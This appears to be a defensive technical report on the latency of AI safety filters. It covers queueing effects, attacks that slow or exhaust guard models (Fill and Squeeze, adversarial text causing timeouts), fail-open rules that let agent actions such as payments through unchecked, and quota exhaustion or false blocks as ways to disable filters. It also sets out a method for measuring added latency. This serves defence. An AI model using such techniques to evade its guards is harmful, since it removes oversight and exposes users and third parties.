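Here $E[S^2]$ is the mean of the squared service times. The formula assumes that a single worker takes requests in order of arrival and that requests arrive at random and independently. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (Ozbas and Bastopcu, 2026) applies it to a language model that needs a fixed time for each query plus some time for each reasoning token. A generative guard also fits this description.

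Rare slow checks are so harmful because the waiting a check causes grows with the square of its duration. A check that lasts 100 times as long as usual is 100 times as likely to be running when a new request arrives. The new request must wait for the rest of that check, which is also 100 times as long on average. One such check therefore causes 10,000 times as much waiting as an ordinary one.

The table shows the effect for one worker that receives 8 requests a second.

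| Checks | Mean service time | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All take 50 ms | 50 ms | 40% | 17 ms |
| 1% take 5 s, the rest 50 ms | 99.5 ms | 80% | 5 s |
| All take 99.5 ms | 99.5 ms | 80% | 194 ms |
| The slow 1% stop at 0.5 s | 54.5 ms | 44% | 35 ms |
| 2% take 5 s, the rest 50 ms | 149 ms | 119% | Grows without limit |

When 1% of checks take five seconds, the mean service time doubles, but the mean wait becomes about 300 times as long. If every check took the mean of 99.5 ms, the worker would be just as busy, but the mean wait would be only 194 ms. The remaining factor of about 25 arises because some checks take much longer than others.

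Without a time limit, the queue keeps growing once slow checks exceed about 1.5% of all checks. Stopping slow checks after half a second reduces the mean wait to 35 ms, but the operator then needs a rule for handling unfinished checks.

Yang, Jiao and Xu (2024), in *A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length*, simulated a similar limit on the length of a language model's answers. Lowering the maximum from 3,000 tokens to 1,600 reduced the mean wait by 59%, to 23 seconds. Nearly 30% of answers in this simulation would have been longer than 1,600 tokens, although the paper concludes that limiting a small fraction of requests is enough. A filter whose slow checks are rare could reduce the wait by more while cutting off far fewer checks.

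Real workloads can be more uneven than the example, in which the slow 1% of checks account for half the work. Harchol-Balter and Scully cite a study of Google's job scheduler in which the largest 1% of jobs accounted for 99% of the work (*The most common queueing theory questions asked by computer systems practitioners*). They add that requests arriving in bursts wait longer than evenly spaced ones, even at the same average rate.

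The wait also rises steeply as utilisation approaches 100%. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) simulated a queue of data transfers that all took the same time. The p99 wait was about three times the service time at 50% utilisation, seven times at 70% and more than 20 times at 90%. The same multiples would apply to a filter with one worker and equally long checks. Checks of varying length would make the waits longer.

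### Several workers

Most large services run several workers. Harchol-Balter and Scully recommend having them share one queue, so that a request waits only when all of them are busy.

Suppose four workers share 32 requests a second, and 1% of checks again take five seconds. Utilisation is still 80%, but the mean wait is about 0.9 seconds by a common approximation, compared with five seconds for the single worker. The exact figure is uncertain. Gupta, Harchol-Balter and colleagues (2009) proved in *On the inapproximability of M/G/K* that no approximation using only the mean and variance of service times can be accurate for every workload.

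Sharing a queue doesn't remove the problem. If three of the four workers are running slow checks, requests arrive over one and a half times as fast as the fourth can handle them. If all four start slow checks at the same time, 160 more requests arrive during the five seconds before any worker is free.

An operator can also send long jobs to separate servers, so that short jobs wait only for other short jobs. Harchol-Balter and Scully describe a method for cases where the operator can't predict which jobs will be long. Every job starts on a server for short jobs, and any job that exceeds a time limit there starts again on a server for long ones.

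### Continuous batching

Head-of-line blocking occurs when a long job makes shorter ones wait until it finishes. *Clairvoyant* (2026) distinguishes servers that handle one request at a time, where a short request may have to wait for the rest of a long one, from servers such as vLLM that use continuous batching. With continuous batching, the server generates one token for each active request, then replaces any finished requests with waiting ones. A long answer occupies one place in the batch while the server processes shorter requests in the others.

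This works well when requests take long only because the model writes long outputs. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that ran 40 short requests, first alone and then alongside eight requests of 800 tokens each. The long requests increased the median time for short ones by 2% to 7% and the p99 by 0% to 4%. The usual rule of thumb would have predicted a p99 two to ten times as high.

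Long inputs are harder to handle, and they matter more for guards that write only a short verdict. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) explains that even with continuous batching, a long prefill can delay the next tokens of other requests. Newer servers split long inputs into chunks and do other work between them. According to *FlowPrefill* (2026), small chunks waste GPU time on repeated memory access and kernel launches, while large chunks bring back much of the delay.

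Continuous batching doesn't add capacity either. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tested an eight-billion-parameter model on one GPU with vLLM and a 45-second deadline. With reasoning turned on, 79.2% of scored answers were valid and on time when 8 requests arrived together, but only 1.4% were when 56 did. With reasoning turned off, every scored answer met the deadline, but the average time still rose from 2.6 to 14.2 seconds with 56 requests. These figures show how requests compete for a GPU, but simultaneous bursts are harsher than ordinary traffic, so they don't show what a typical user would experience.

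### When the GPU's memory fills up

A server keeps intermediate results for every active request in a part of GPU memory called the key-value (KV) cache. Longer requests take up more of the cache. When it is full, new requests have to wait, and the server may remove a running request and later repeat some of its work.

In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) confirmed that long outputs cause other users little delay while there is enough memory. Even when attack requests made up 50% to 75% of the traffic, ordinary users' time to first token (the wait before an answer begins) increased by only about 3% to 5.7%.

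They then tested an attack called Fill and Squeeze, which keeps the shared memory at or near its limit. The table gives the mean time to first token for ordinary users.

| Model | No attack | Under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 11.05 s | about 75 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 97.83 s | about 742 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 5.31 s | about 68 |

The p99 for Qwen3-8B reached 400 seconds, so the slowest ordinary requests waited more than six minutes for an answer to begin.

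Long outputs seem harmless to other users only while the server has memory to spare. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks, which only make outputs longer, are largely ineffective against modern servers. Their results only partly support this. In the same test, one of the earlier attacks raised the DeepSeek-based model's mean from 0.08 to 13.29 seconds, more than the version of Fill and Squeeze in the table did.

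The researchers used vLLM's default settings, with no limit on how much memory one customer could use and no input filter. The results in the table come from a single GPU. When the researchers split the model across four GPUs instead of two, the delays fell considerably, and with eight GPUs the attack no longer worked at the strengths they tried. Heavy ordinary traffic made the delays longer because it had already filled part of the memory.

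The study targeted a main model's server, not a filter. A guard model on the same server would have to wait for the same memory. This is a good reason to give the guard its own GPU, so that long answers from the main model can't delay it.

### One guard shared by four agents

Zhou and colleagues tested a set-up in which a supervisor agent gave tasks to four worker agents and one guard checked all their messages, one at a time. Adversarial text that reached one worker kept the guard busy for more than 12 minutes. Throughput fell by 23.3%, and the other workers waited 113 to 146 seconds.

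The fall in throughput alone doesn't show that the other workers were affected. The group would have lost about a quarter of its output if just one worker had stopped. The waiting times are better evidence, because an ordinary check took only about five seconds.

A guard that handles one message at a time has the same weakness as the single worker in the queueing example. A guard that used continuous batching would probably have delayed the other agents much less, if it had enough memory.

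### When a slow check becomes a failed service

Gu and colleagues identify six conditions that determine whether a slow component makes a whole service fail. One is the component's share of the critical path, the sequence of steps that must finish before the user gets a response. If the filter normally takes a share $f$ of the total time and an attack makes it $A$ times as slow, the whole response takes

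$$1 + f(A-1)$$

times as long. Suppose a response normally takes two seconds, including 50 ms for the filter, so $f$ is 2.5%. A check that takes five seconds is 100 times as slow as usual, but it makes the response only about 3.5 times as long, or seven seconds. The survey gives an example from autonomous driving in which an attack slowed object tracking by a factor of 454 but the whole camera system by only 28.

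Whether seven seconds is too long depends on the slack, the time between a normal response and the deadline. With a ten-second deadline, the filter would have to take more than 161 times as long as normal to make a request late, not counting time spent waiting in the queue. If the mean wait were five seconds, some ordinary requests would miss the deadline even though their own checks took only 50 ms.

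Existing caps can prevent a missed deadline, but they may cause other failures, such as truncated text or refused requests. In one system that Gu and colleagues cite, the defences either made throughput collapse or lost 96.7% of the data. A cap can also be too high to help. Of 1,455 public translation models in another study, 1,370 had output limits of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than they typically needed.

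Delays can also accumulate. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) describes a model server that completed about 4.4% fewer requests per second than arrived, so its queue kept growing. According to the paper's queueing model, a request that arrived after an hour would wait nearly three minutes.

A queue also takes time to clear after an attack. If 2% of checks took five seconds each during a ten-minute attack, the single worker in the queueing example would build up about 115 seconds of unfinished work. After the slow inputs stopped, it would need about three more minutes to catch up, because new requests would still be arriving.

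Shared resources are a further condition, since they allow one user's request to delay others, as in the GateDrain simulation.

The last condition is the fallback rule, which determines what happens when a result arrives late. In a driving simulation that Gu and colleagues describe, one latency attack caused crashes in about 95% of runs. A vehicle that stopped safely when its tracking fell behind would have been delayed instead of crashing. A filter's fallback rule likewise either blocks an unchecked request or lets it through.

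### Retries

Users and client software often resend a request that seems stuck. If the filter keeps working on the abandoned request, the retry adds a second check.

In the queueing example, 1% of checks take five seconds and utilisation is 80%. If clients retried each slow request once, the number of slow checks would double and utilisation would rise to about 120%, even if no one retried an ordinary request. The queue would then grow until ordinary requests timed out too, causing more retries. This cycle can keep a filter overloaded after the original slow inputs have stopped. Cancelling abandoned checks prevents much of the extra work.

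### Automatic scaling and its cost

Many services add servers automatically when demand rises, but the queue keeps growing while each new server starts and loads its model. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* similarly recommends treating 60% to 70% utilisation as the maximum for network links and adding capacity early enough to allow for setup time.

Delays also depend on which measurement triggers scaling. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) compares two ways to choose the number of servers, one based on throughput and the other on a queueing model. In one scenario, the throughput method missed the latency target in 22 of 64 control periods, and its queue reached 194 requests. The queueing-model method missed the target in seven periods and had no queue. These results use the average latency in each period,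 so some individual requests may have missed the target in other periods.

A system that adds capacity based only on the number of requests might not add any when some inputs are slow to check. In the queueing example, the filter receives 8 requests a second whether or not some of them are slow.

If scaling does keep up, the operator pays for the extra work instead of making users wait. To keep utilisation at 40% in the example, the operator would need twice as many servers if 1% of checks took five seconds, and about six times as many if 5% did. OWASP calls this "denial of wallet". Capping the number of servers limits the bill, but the queue starts to grow again once the service reaches the cap.

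### Agents that call the filter at every step

Queueing delays add up over an agent's task. A task with twenty checks takes about 100 seconds longer if the mean wait is five seconds, but only about a third of a second longer if the mean wait is 17 ms.

One piece of text can also cause several checks. In another of Zhou and colleagues' tests, an agent passed fetched content to three specialist agents, triggering three separate guard calls. They also point out that adversarial text in a code repository can slow later sessions, including those of other developers, until someone removes it.

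However, an agent that waits for each verdict before sending its next request adds only one request at a time, so the queue from a fixed number of such agents can't grow without limit. Harchol-Balter and Scully call this a closed-loop system. They say that delays in such systems are generally much shorter than in open ones at the same utilisation, and that uneven job sizes matter less. The limit no longer holds if the agents resend requests without waiting, or if new agents keep starting while the old ones are stuck.

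## What happens when a check runs out of time

Stopping a slow check frees the filter for other requests but leaves one request without a verdict, so the software needs a rule for handling it. A fail-open rule lets the request through, and a fail-closed rule blocks it. Other designs run a simpler check, restrict what the model may do, or ask a person to decide.

### Who bears the harm

| Rule | What the user gets | Who bears the harm |
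|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | Normal service after a delay | Anyone hurt by an unchecked answer or action |
| Fail-closed | A refusal after a delay | The user, even if the request was harmless |
| Simpler check | Usually normal service | Anyone hurt by an attack that the simpler check misses |
| Restricted mode | Part of the service, such as reading but not paying | Users who needed the rest |
| Human review | A decision once someone has looked | Reviewers, and users who have to wait |

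A fail-open rule can harm people who have never used the service, such as the recipient of a fraudulent email that an agent sent without a check. A fail-closed rule mostly harms users, and it harms some more than others because checks on text in languages that need more tokens, such as Shan, are more likely to reach a fixed time limit.

Cloudflare's engineers had to make this choice by hand during the July 2019 outage. They turned the firewall off, which made it fail open.

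### A 30-second limit on ten shopping tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested both rules on their web agent. They built a ten-page online shop and gave the agent ten tasks, such as searching, filling a cart and checking out. A guard model rated each action before the agent took it. The agent did the tasks once on a clean site and three times with adversarial text on the pages.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Mean guard time per step | Timeouts |
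|---|---|---|---|
| Clean site | 5 of 10 | 1.28 s | 0 |
| Attack, no 30-second limit | 4 of 10 | 35.28 s | 5 |
| Attack, timeouts allow the action | 6 of 10 | 22.30 s | 17 |
| Attack, timeouts block the action | 3 of 10 | 57.51 s | 34 |

The agent completed the most tasks when a timeout let the action proceed, but this was a safety failure. The score counts completed tasks whether or not the guard reviewed them, so an agent with no guard might score just as well. In the checkout task, ten checks timed out over 11 steps, and the agent entered payment details and submitted the payment without a review. The user had asked for this purchase, so the payment did no harm, but the guard would not have stopped a harmful action at any of those ten steps.

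Zhou and colleagues say success was higher because the adversarial text made the guard block legitimate actions, and timeouts removed some of those blocks. This could explain why the agent did better with the "allow" rule than under attack with no time limit. It doesn't explain why the agent also did better than on the clean site, which had no adversarial text.

Chance could easily explain a difference of one task. With five successes in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Even the gap between six successes and three is weak evidence. If the choice of rule made no difference and the runs were independent, a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time.

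The timeout counts are more informative. Under the "block" rule, 34 of 55 actions (62%) timed out, so the attack clearly interfered with the agent's work. The 30-second limit also still allowed long delays. It was 23 times the guard's normal time, and the ten timeouts in the checkout task alone would have taken five minutes.

The times in the table warrant some caution. A mean of 57.51 seconds is hard to reconcile with a 30-second limit unless some steps included more than one call to the guard. The condition without that limit also recorded five timeouts, so some other limit probably applied.

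The web test shows that a check can be skipped, but not that a harmful action gets through as a result. Zhou and colleagues report that in their multi-agent test, a guard that had exhausted its output limit passed malicious content it would normally block. Elsewhere, they more cautiously call such a bypass "a plausible consequence" of fail-open designs. There is much more evidence for the attack's effect on availability.

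### Fallback rules hidden in the code

The code that reads a guard's answer sometimes determines the fallback rule. ShieldAgent, the desktop guard in the same study, puts its label at the end of its output. If an output limit cuts off the label, the parser treats the action as unsafe, so the system fails closed. A parser that blocked only when it found the word "unsafe" might allow the same action.

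An operator can find the actual rule by making the guard time out, return an error, and stop mid-answer in separate tests, because these failures may follow different code paths and give different results.

### What hosted filters do

Operators who buy a filter as a service also get its provider's fallback rule, unless they override it. The main services differ.

| Service | If the check fails or is late | Version |
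|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI content filter | Request continues unchecked | April 2026 |
| Model Armor on Google's agent platform | Request continues unchecked | February 2026 |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Depends on the operator's settings | August 2026 |
| AISIX gateway with Azure's filter | Gateway blocks the request by default | Undated |

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI models, has a built-in content filter. If the filter is down or "unable to complete the operation in time, your request still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response has the normal success code, 200, but includes an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this object.

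An application that makes this check can turn the fail-open rule into a fail-closed one by withholding the answer or refusing to run the action the answer proposes. This is harder if the application streams the answer, because the user may already have read part of it.

Model Armor is Google's service for screening prompts and responses. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* lists conditions under which the platform "skips the Model Armor sanitization step and continues processing the request", such as Model Armor being temporarily unreachable or unavailable in the region. But if the operator's Model Armor template, which holds the filter settings, doesn't exist in the region, the request fails with an error.

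A skipped check can be hard to notice. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from a testing software company, says that the platform's responses don't include detailed results for each filter. It directs developers who need them to Google's logs or Model Armor's own interface. An answer with no sign of a block could mean that the filter approved the text or never ran.

Cloudflare's AI Gateway passes requests between applications and models, and can check them with Llama Guard 3. The operator sets each category of harm to either block a request or only flag it. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, if any category is set to block and the guard doesn't respond, "the request will be blocked". If a category is set to flag and the guard doesn't respond, the request "will proceed without evaluation".

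This is a sensible default, because flagged requests would have gone through anyway and the operator loses only the record in an outage. But a single blocking category makes the filter fail closed, so an operator who adds one to block a rare harm also makes every request depend on the guard being available.

TrueFoundry, which sells another gateway, recommends that operators start with its "Audit" setting, which shows what the guard would catch without affecting users. It recommends moving next to "Enforce But Ignore On Error", so that an outage at the guard's provider doesn't take the application down, and then to "Enforce" if they need strict compliance. The second setting suits accidental outages, but an attacker who can cause errors can use it to switch the guard off for chosen requests.

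### Long texts and busy periods

Input and rate limits can also leave a request without a verdict, even when the filter is working normally. These limits differ greatly between two widely used services.

| Service | Longest input | Treatment of longer input | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters for the prompt, and 10,000 across up to five documents | Returns an error | 1,000 requests per 10 seconds |
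| Model Armor | 4 MB | Skips the check | 1,200 requests per minute per project |

Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, as it stood in December 2025, gives the limits for Prompt Shields, Microsoft's detector of jailbreaks and prompt injection. It still described the detector as a preview, so the figures may be out of date. Microsoft's 2024 guide *Prompt Shields* documents the error for longer inputs. An error is safer than silently skipping the check, provided that the calling software doesn't treat the error as approval.

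Google Cloud's 4 MB limit, from August 2026, is far higher, but its prompt-injection filter has a separate limit of 10,000 tokens. That is about 40,000 characters of ordinary English, or roughly 1% of 4 MB. In 2025 the token limit was 2,000, and Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* warned that detection became less accurate beyond it, "but no error is returned". An operator who wants all of a text checked should therefore split it well before it reaches 4 MB.

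In April 2026, Google Cloud listed a rate limit for Model Armor equivalent to 20 requests a second per project. If an agent's task needs twenty checks, the project can handle 60 tasks a minute. Checking the model's answers as well would halve that. Google Cloud says Model Armor typically returns error 429 (too many requests) when a project exceeds its quota. If an application ignores this error and continues, anyone who can use up the quota can turn off the filter for every user of the project.

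Splitting long texts avoids the input limit but takes more requests and more time. The AISIX gateway sends at most 10,000 characters to Azure's filter in each call and checks the pieces one after another. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, part of the gateway's documentation, warns that the timeout applies to each call and that neither the number of pieces nor the total time is limited. A text of a million characters needs 100 calls, so with a two-second timeout the whole check could take up to 200 seconds without any call timing out.

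A useful time limit has to cover the whole check, including any retries. It should also cover time in the queue, since the user experiences all of these as one delay.

### Blocking requests without slowing them

An attacker can also deny service without causing any delay, by triggering false blocks. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), Zhang, Xiong and Mao made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of users' harmless requests by adding about 30 characters to the template that formatted those requests.

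### Does the attacker win under either rule?

Zhou and colleagues argue that with any fixed timeout policy "the attacker wins regardless of which failure mode the defender chooses". A fail-open rule lets unchecked actions through, and a fail-closed rule stops the agent from working. Their results support this for a system that applies one rule to every action and has no other fallback. But an operator can apply different rules to different actions, and some attackers gain more from one outcome than the other.

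An attacker who controls only a web page gains little by stopping agents from using it, since they could take the page offline themselves. A fail-closed rule does more harm when the attacker's text sits among other people's content, such as in a shared code repository, or when checking it ties up a guard that other users need. The operator can limit this harm by having the agent discard newly fetched content whose check times out and continue from its earlier state, so that the attacker blocks only their own text. This works only if the agent discards the content before it can influence the next step, and it doesn't help if the task depends on that content.

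The best rule also depends on the action. Let $q$ be the probability that an action with an unfinished check is harmful, $H$ the cost of letting a harmful action through, and $B$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Failing open has an expected cost of $qH$, and failing closed has an expected cost of $(1-q)B$. Failing closed is therefore cheaper when

$$q > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

Suppose that blocking a harmless product search does 1 unit of harm and allowing a harmful one does 10. Failing closed, which means blocking any search whose check runs out of time, is then worthwhile only if more than about 9% of those searches are harmful. If the figures for a payment are 10 and 1,000, the threshold is about 1%. If 5% of the timed-out requests are harmful in both cases, the operator should let those searches through and block those payments.

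This makes the attack much less useful in the shopping test. The agent could have kept searching and filling the cart despite timeouts, then asked the user to confirm the payment. The attack would have caused delays and one extra question, instead of an unreviewed payment or a failed task.

The value of $q$ also depends on why the check timed out. During an outage, checks fail regardless of the input, so $q$ is about the same as in ordinary traffic. If one check runs for 30 seconds while others finish normally, its input is more suspicious, although it may still be a harmless document that is hard to process. A request that timed out while waiting behind a slow check is no more suspicious than usual. If the filter records waiting time and running time separately, it can tell these cases apart and put a request that timed out while waiting back in the queue instead of blocking it.

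For this to work, ordinary code has to identify risky actions. The coding agent OpenHands instead lets the model rate the risk of its own actions. The model never rated an action high risk on clean projects, but it wrongly rated legitimate actions medium or high risk when a README or configuration file contained adversarial text. Similar text might also be able to lower a rating.

Sorting actions by type is easy when an agent has separate functions for reading a file and sending money. It is harder for a web agent, because a click can open a menu or submit an order. The operator may need to enforce the rule where the action takes effect, for example by requiring the user to approve each payment with the bank. Some actions that seem only to read information can do harm, because a request for a web page can carry private data in its address.

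A simpler check can decide some of the remaining cases quickly, but an attacker may slow the main guard to reach a weaker one. Small models missed many attacks in Koutidis and colleagues' tests and failed to recognise Zhou and colleagues' adversarial text. A narrow rule about the action is more reliable here than a second check of the text. For example, code can check that a payment goes to the shop the user named and stays within a set amount, however long the page is.

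Human review works only if the other rules leave few cases for people to decide. Asking the user about every timeout in the "block" condition would have meant 34 questions over ten shopping tasks, and a user who gets that many may approve everything without reading. Asking only about payments would keep the number small, and an attacker could not increase it by slowing down searches.

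## How to measure average and worst-case added latency

An operator should measure how much latency the filter adds to both ordinary and slow requests before choosing a time limit, because a limit that suits the ordinary ones may be far too short or too long for the slow ones. The procedure below works for any input filter. It needs a test copy of the service, since slow inputs on the live service would delay real users and could use up a shared quota.

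1. Time each input with the filter on and with it off, and record the difference.
2. Sort the inputs into classes, such as ordinary traffic, altered text and long documents. Give each class of altered text a harmless control of the same length.
3. Send at least 299 different inputs from each class, or 2,995 if the slowest one in a thousand matters.
4. For each input, record the time of every stage, the number of tokens and the verdict.
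5. Repeat the test with requests arriving at a fixed rate, and raise the share of hostile inputs in small steps.
6. During that test, measure the latency of the ordinary requests separately.

### Timing with the filter on and off

For each input $i$, the added latency is the difference between the two response times:

$$d_i = T_i^{\text{on}} - T_i^{\text{off}}$$

The mean of these differences equals the difference between the two mean response times. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which tests nine jailbreak guardrails in 13 set-ups, reports this figure as "extra delay".

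Percentiles don't work this way, so the operator has to keep the difference for each request. Suppose that without the filter 2% of answers take ten seconds and the rest take two. The filter adds 50 ms to most requests but three seconds to a different 2%, whose answers take two seconds. The p99 response time rises only from 10 to 10.05 seconds, but the p99 of the differences is three seconds, the delay the filter adds to the requests it checks most slowly.

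Variation in the main model's generation time can also hide the filter's effect. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, timed a seven-billion-parameter model on 50 malware prompts, with and without a classifier that checks each prompt together with its answer. Without the classifier, an answer took 8.70 seconds on average. With the classifier in its "strict" mode, generation took 8.27 seconds and the check took 0.10 seconds, a total of 8.37. The total was lower because the model's answers took less time in that run. The classifier can't have caused this, since it runs after the model has finished writing.

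The operator can remove this noise by replacing the main model with a small program that returns the same answer after the same delay every time. If the filter runs in parallel with the main model, that delay should match the model's usual response time. The operator should also alternate which run comes first, since some servers store work from one request and reuse it for an identical one.

Added latency can be negative if the filter blocks a request before the main model runs. For example, if a filter takes three seconds to block a request the model would have answered in eight, the added latency is minus five seconds. Wang and colleagues found negative added latency for some input filters under attack. For blocked requests, the operator should instead report the time until the verdict, because the filter is busy for that long and other requests may be waiting for it.

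### Mean, percentiles, maximum and worst case

Reports often use "worst case" for any large number. Four different figures are useful, and they answer different questions.

| Figure | What it tells the operator |
|---|---|
| Mean | How much computing capacity this mix of inputs needs |
| p95, p99 | How long the slower requests take in traffic like the test traffic |
| Observed maximum | The longest time anyone has found so far |
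| Proven worst case | A limit that no input can exceed |

A test measures the highest latency among the inputs tried, but it cannot prove that no other input is slower. Lower-case letters alone can form $26^{1000}$ different texts of 1,000 characters, far too many to test. The slow inputs may also share a feature that the test set lacks, such as the long unbroken strings that slow a tokeniser with quadratic running time.

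A proven worst case has to come from limits in the software. Suppose a guard model accepts at most 8,000 tokens and writes at most 300. If it reads 10,000 tokens a second and writes 50, a check takes at most 0.8 + 6 = 6.8 seconds. The limits cap only the amount of work. The time also depends on the speeds, which are measured and fall when other requests use the same GPU. The figure also leaves out cleaning, tokenising and waiting in the queue, each of which needs its own limit.

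Gu and colleagues note that developers of embedded systems often compare the worst-case execution time with a deadline. An operator can do the same for a filter. If the proven worst case is shorter than the time limit, a check can time out only if it spends time waiting. If nobody has proved an upper bound, the operator should state this in the results instead of presenting the observed maximum as one.

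### Which inputs to send

A random sample of recent requests, with private details removed, is the best source of ordinary traffic. An operator without recent requests can use public collections. Wang and colleagues used 805 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that look harmful. The OR-Bench prompts are especially useful for testing a cascade, because a quick first check is more likely to be inconclusive on them.

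Altered text should come from published collections, with a separate class for each type, such as encodings, ciphers, odd spacing and look-alike characters. Combining the types would hide slowness that affects only one of them. Wang and colleagues use broader groups: manual, optimisation-based, generation-based, implicit and multi-turn jailbreaks. Their implicit group contains both disguised requests and translations into languages that safety training covers poorly. Latency tests should separate these, since a disguised request in plain English may use no extra tokens while a Bengali translation may use many.

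Researchers built nearly all of these collections to evade filters, not to slow them, so the delays they produce are a lower bound on what a determined attacker could cause. Zhou and colleagues designed inputs specifically to slow guards, and these made the guards' reasoning at least 13 times as long. Ordinary jailbreak prompts may lengthen it far less.

Long inputs should be harmless documents of increasing length, up to the filter's limit and slightly beyond it. Documents over the limit show whether the filter truncates the text, returns an error or skips the check. The test should also include source code, tables and text in the service's less common languages, because honest users send them.

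Within each class, the operator should report times for blocked, passed and escalated inputs separately, because they can differ greatly, as they did for Gate AI and for Koutidis and colleagues' NeMo Guardrails set-up. A combined mean depends on the share of inputs with each outcome, so an update that changes only the verdicts could appear to change the filter's speed.

### Why the control must have the same length

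Abdulkadir timed the classifier on 50 prompts of each type. Checking a prompt together with its answer took about 0.08 seconds for benign prompts, 0.10 for malware prompts and 0.12 for jailbreak prompts, which is 50% longer than for benign ones. The times barely changed when he altered the main model's safety instructions, so the gap is unlikely to be random noise.

Length could explain the whole difference, because Abdulkadir did not match the three groups for length and well-known jailbreak prompts tend to be long. The result therefore doesn't show that hostile text is harder for the classifier to process.

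To separate the effect of the alteration from that of length, the operator pairs each altered text with a harmless one of nearly the same number of characters, say within 5%, and compares how long the filter takes on each. A second control, with the same number of tokens as the altered text, shows how much of any slowdown comes from token inflation. For the 613-character passage that Zychlinski and Kainan encoded, which came to 294 tokens once encoded, the first control would be 613 characters of ordinary prose and the second about 1,400.

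Suppose the encoded passage takes 90 ms, the control with the same number of characters takes 40 ms, and the control with the same number of tokens takes 80 ms. Of the 50 ms slowdown, 40 ms comes from the extra tokens. The other 10 ms must have a different cause, such as decoding. An operator could reduce the 40 ms, but not the 10 ms, by choosing a guard with a better tokeniser.

The measured amplification also depends on the control. Attack texts of 2,000 characters will take several times longer to filter than 200-character chat messages, even if the alterations have no effect. Dividing by the time for a matched control removes the effect of this length difference. The comparison with short messages is still useful for planning capacity, as long as it isn't presented as the effect of obfuscation.

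### How many inputs are enough

By definition, about one request in a hundred takes longer than the p99. If the requests are independent, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains none of these is $0.99^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that figure has to be 5% or less:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

The operator therefore needs 299 inputs. The same calculation gives the other rows.

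| Percentile | Inputs for a 95% chance of seeing one slower request | Inputs for an average of ten slower requests |
|---|---|---|
| p95 | 59 | 200 |
| p99 | 299 | 1,000 |
| p99.9 | 2,995 | 10,000 |

The middle column is a minimum for each class, not for the whole test. In a sample of 299, the slowest request is a cautious estimate of p99, because in 95% of such samples it takes at least as long as the true p99. With 1,000 inputs, the operator can use the fifth-slowest request instead, which is less sensitive to one outlier.

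Ahmed and colleagues timed Reflex-Guard on 100 prompts, after discarding ten warm-up runs. With logistic regression as the classifier, the mean latency was 53.17 ms, the median 40.85 ms and the p99 325.80 ms. A p99 from 100 requests depends on the slowest one or two, and there is only a 63% chance that a sample of that size contains any request beyond the true p99. The slow tail is probably real, because the mean is well above the median, but another 100 prompts could give a very different p99.

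Even the means in that paper vary between measurements:

| Classifier in Reflex-Guard | Mean reported with the percentiles | Mean used for the efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 53.17 ms | 48.92 ms |
| LightGBM | 54.88 ms | 65.24 ms |
| HistGradientBoosting | 69.81 ms | 52.87 ms |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude from the right-hand column that HistGradientBoosting is both faster and better at catching attacks than LightGBM, but in the middle column LightGBM is 15 ms faster. Repeating the whole test on different days would show which differences are consistent.

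Testing more samples need not take long. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia et al., 2025) compared 15 guardrails on 9,543 benign and 1,844 malicious prompts. At 50 ms per check, a filter could process all 11,387 in under ten minutes. By the 95% rule, the malicious prompts would be enough to estimate p99 latency, but not p99.9.

The inputs have to be different texts, because sending one prompt 299 times measures only variation in the machine. To find out why the slowest inputs were slow, an operator can then send each of them ten more times. If an input is slow every time, the text is the cause. If it is slow only once, the cause is probably something like GPU scheduling or memory clean-up, both of which Ahmed and colleagues list among the overheads in their full timings.

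Checks that time out must stay in the results, recorded as taking at least the time limit. Dropping them would remove the slowest requests, and the results would understate latency more as timeouts became more frequent. Even if none of 299 test inputs time out, the true timeout rate could still be as high as 1%.

### Stages, warm-up and token counts

Stage timings show where a slow check spends its time, but they can't replace timing the whole request. Ahmed and colleagues report an end-to-end latency of 37.6 ms for Reflex-Guard, but that figure is the sum of two stages, about 35.3 ms for the embedding model and 2.3 ms for LightGBM. When they timed whole requests, the same version had a mean latency of 54.88 ms and a p99 of 284.73 ms. Overhead between the stages, such as data conversion, accounts for part of the gap.

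A stage that runs on a GPU can also look faster than it is, because the CPU hands over the work and continues without waiting for it to finish. A timer stopped at that point measures only the hand-over. The timing code has to wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the timer, as Abdulkadir's did.

The first requests after a start are often slow because the software still has to load the model, reserve memory and prepare the GPU's programs. If these warm-up runs are discarded, the remaining measurements fairly represent a service that runs all day. But a service that adds servers under load has cold starts when it is already busy, so the operator should time them separately, from the request for a new server to its first verdict. One cold start per test is too few to estimate this delay, but twenty or thirty would give a rough range.

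For every input, the log should hold:

- the number of characters, and the tokens the guard read and wrote;
- the number of windows and model calls;
- the time for cleaning, tokenising, reading and writing, and the wait before each;
- the verdict, whether the input escalated, and whether any stage hit a limit.

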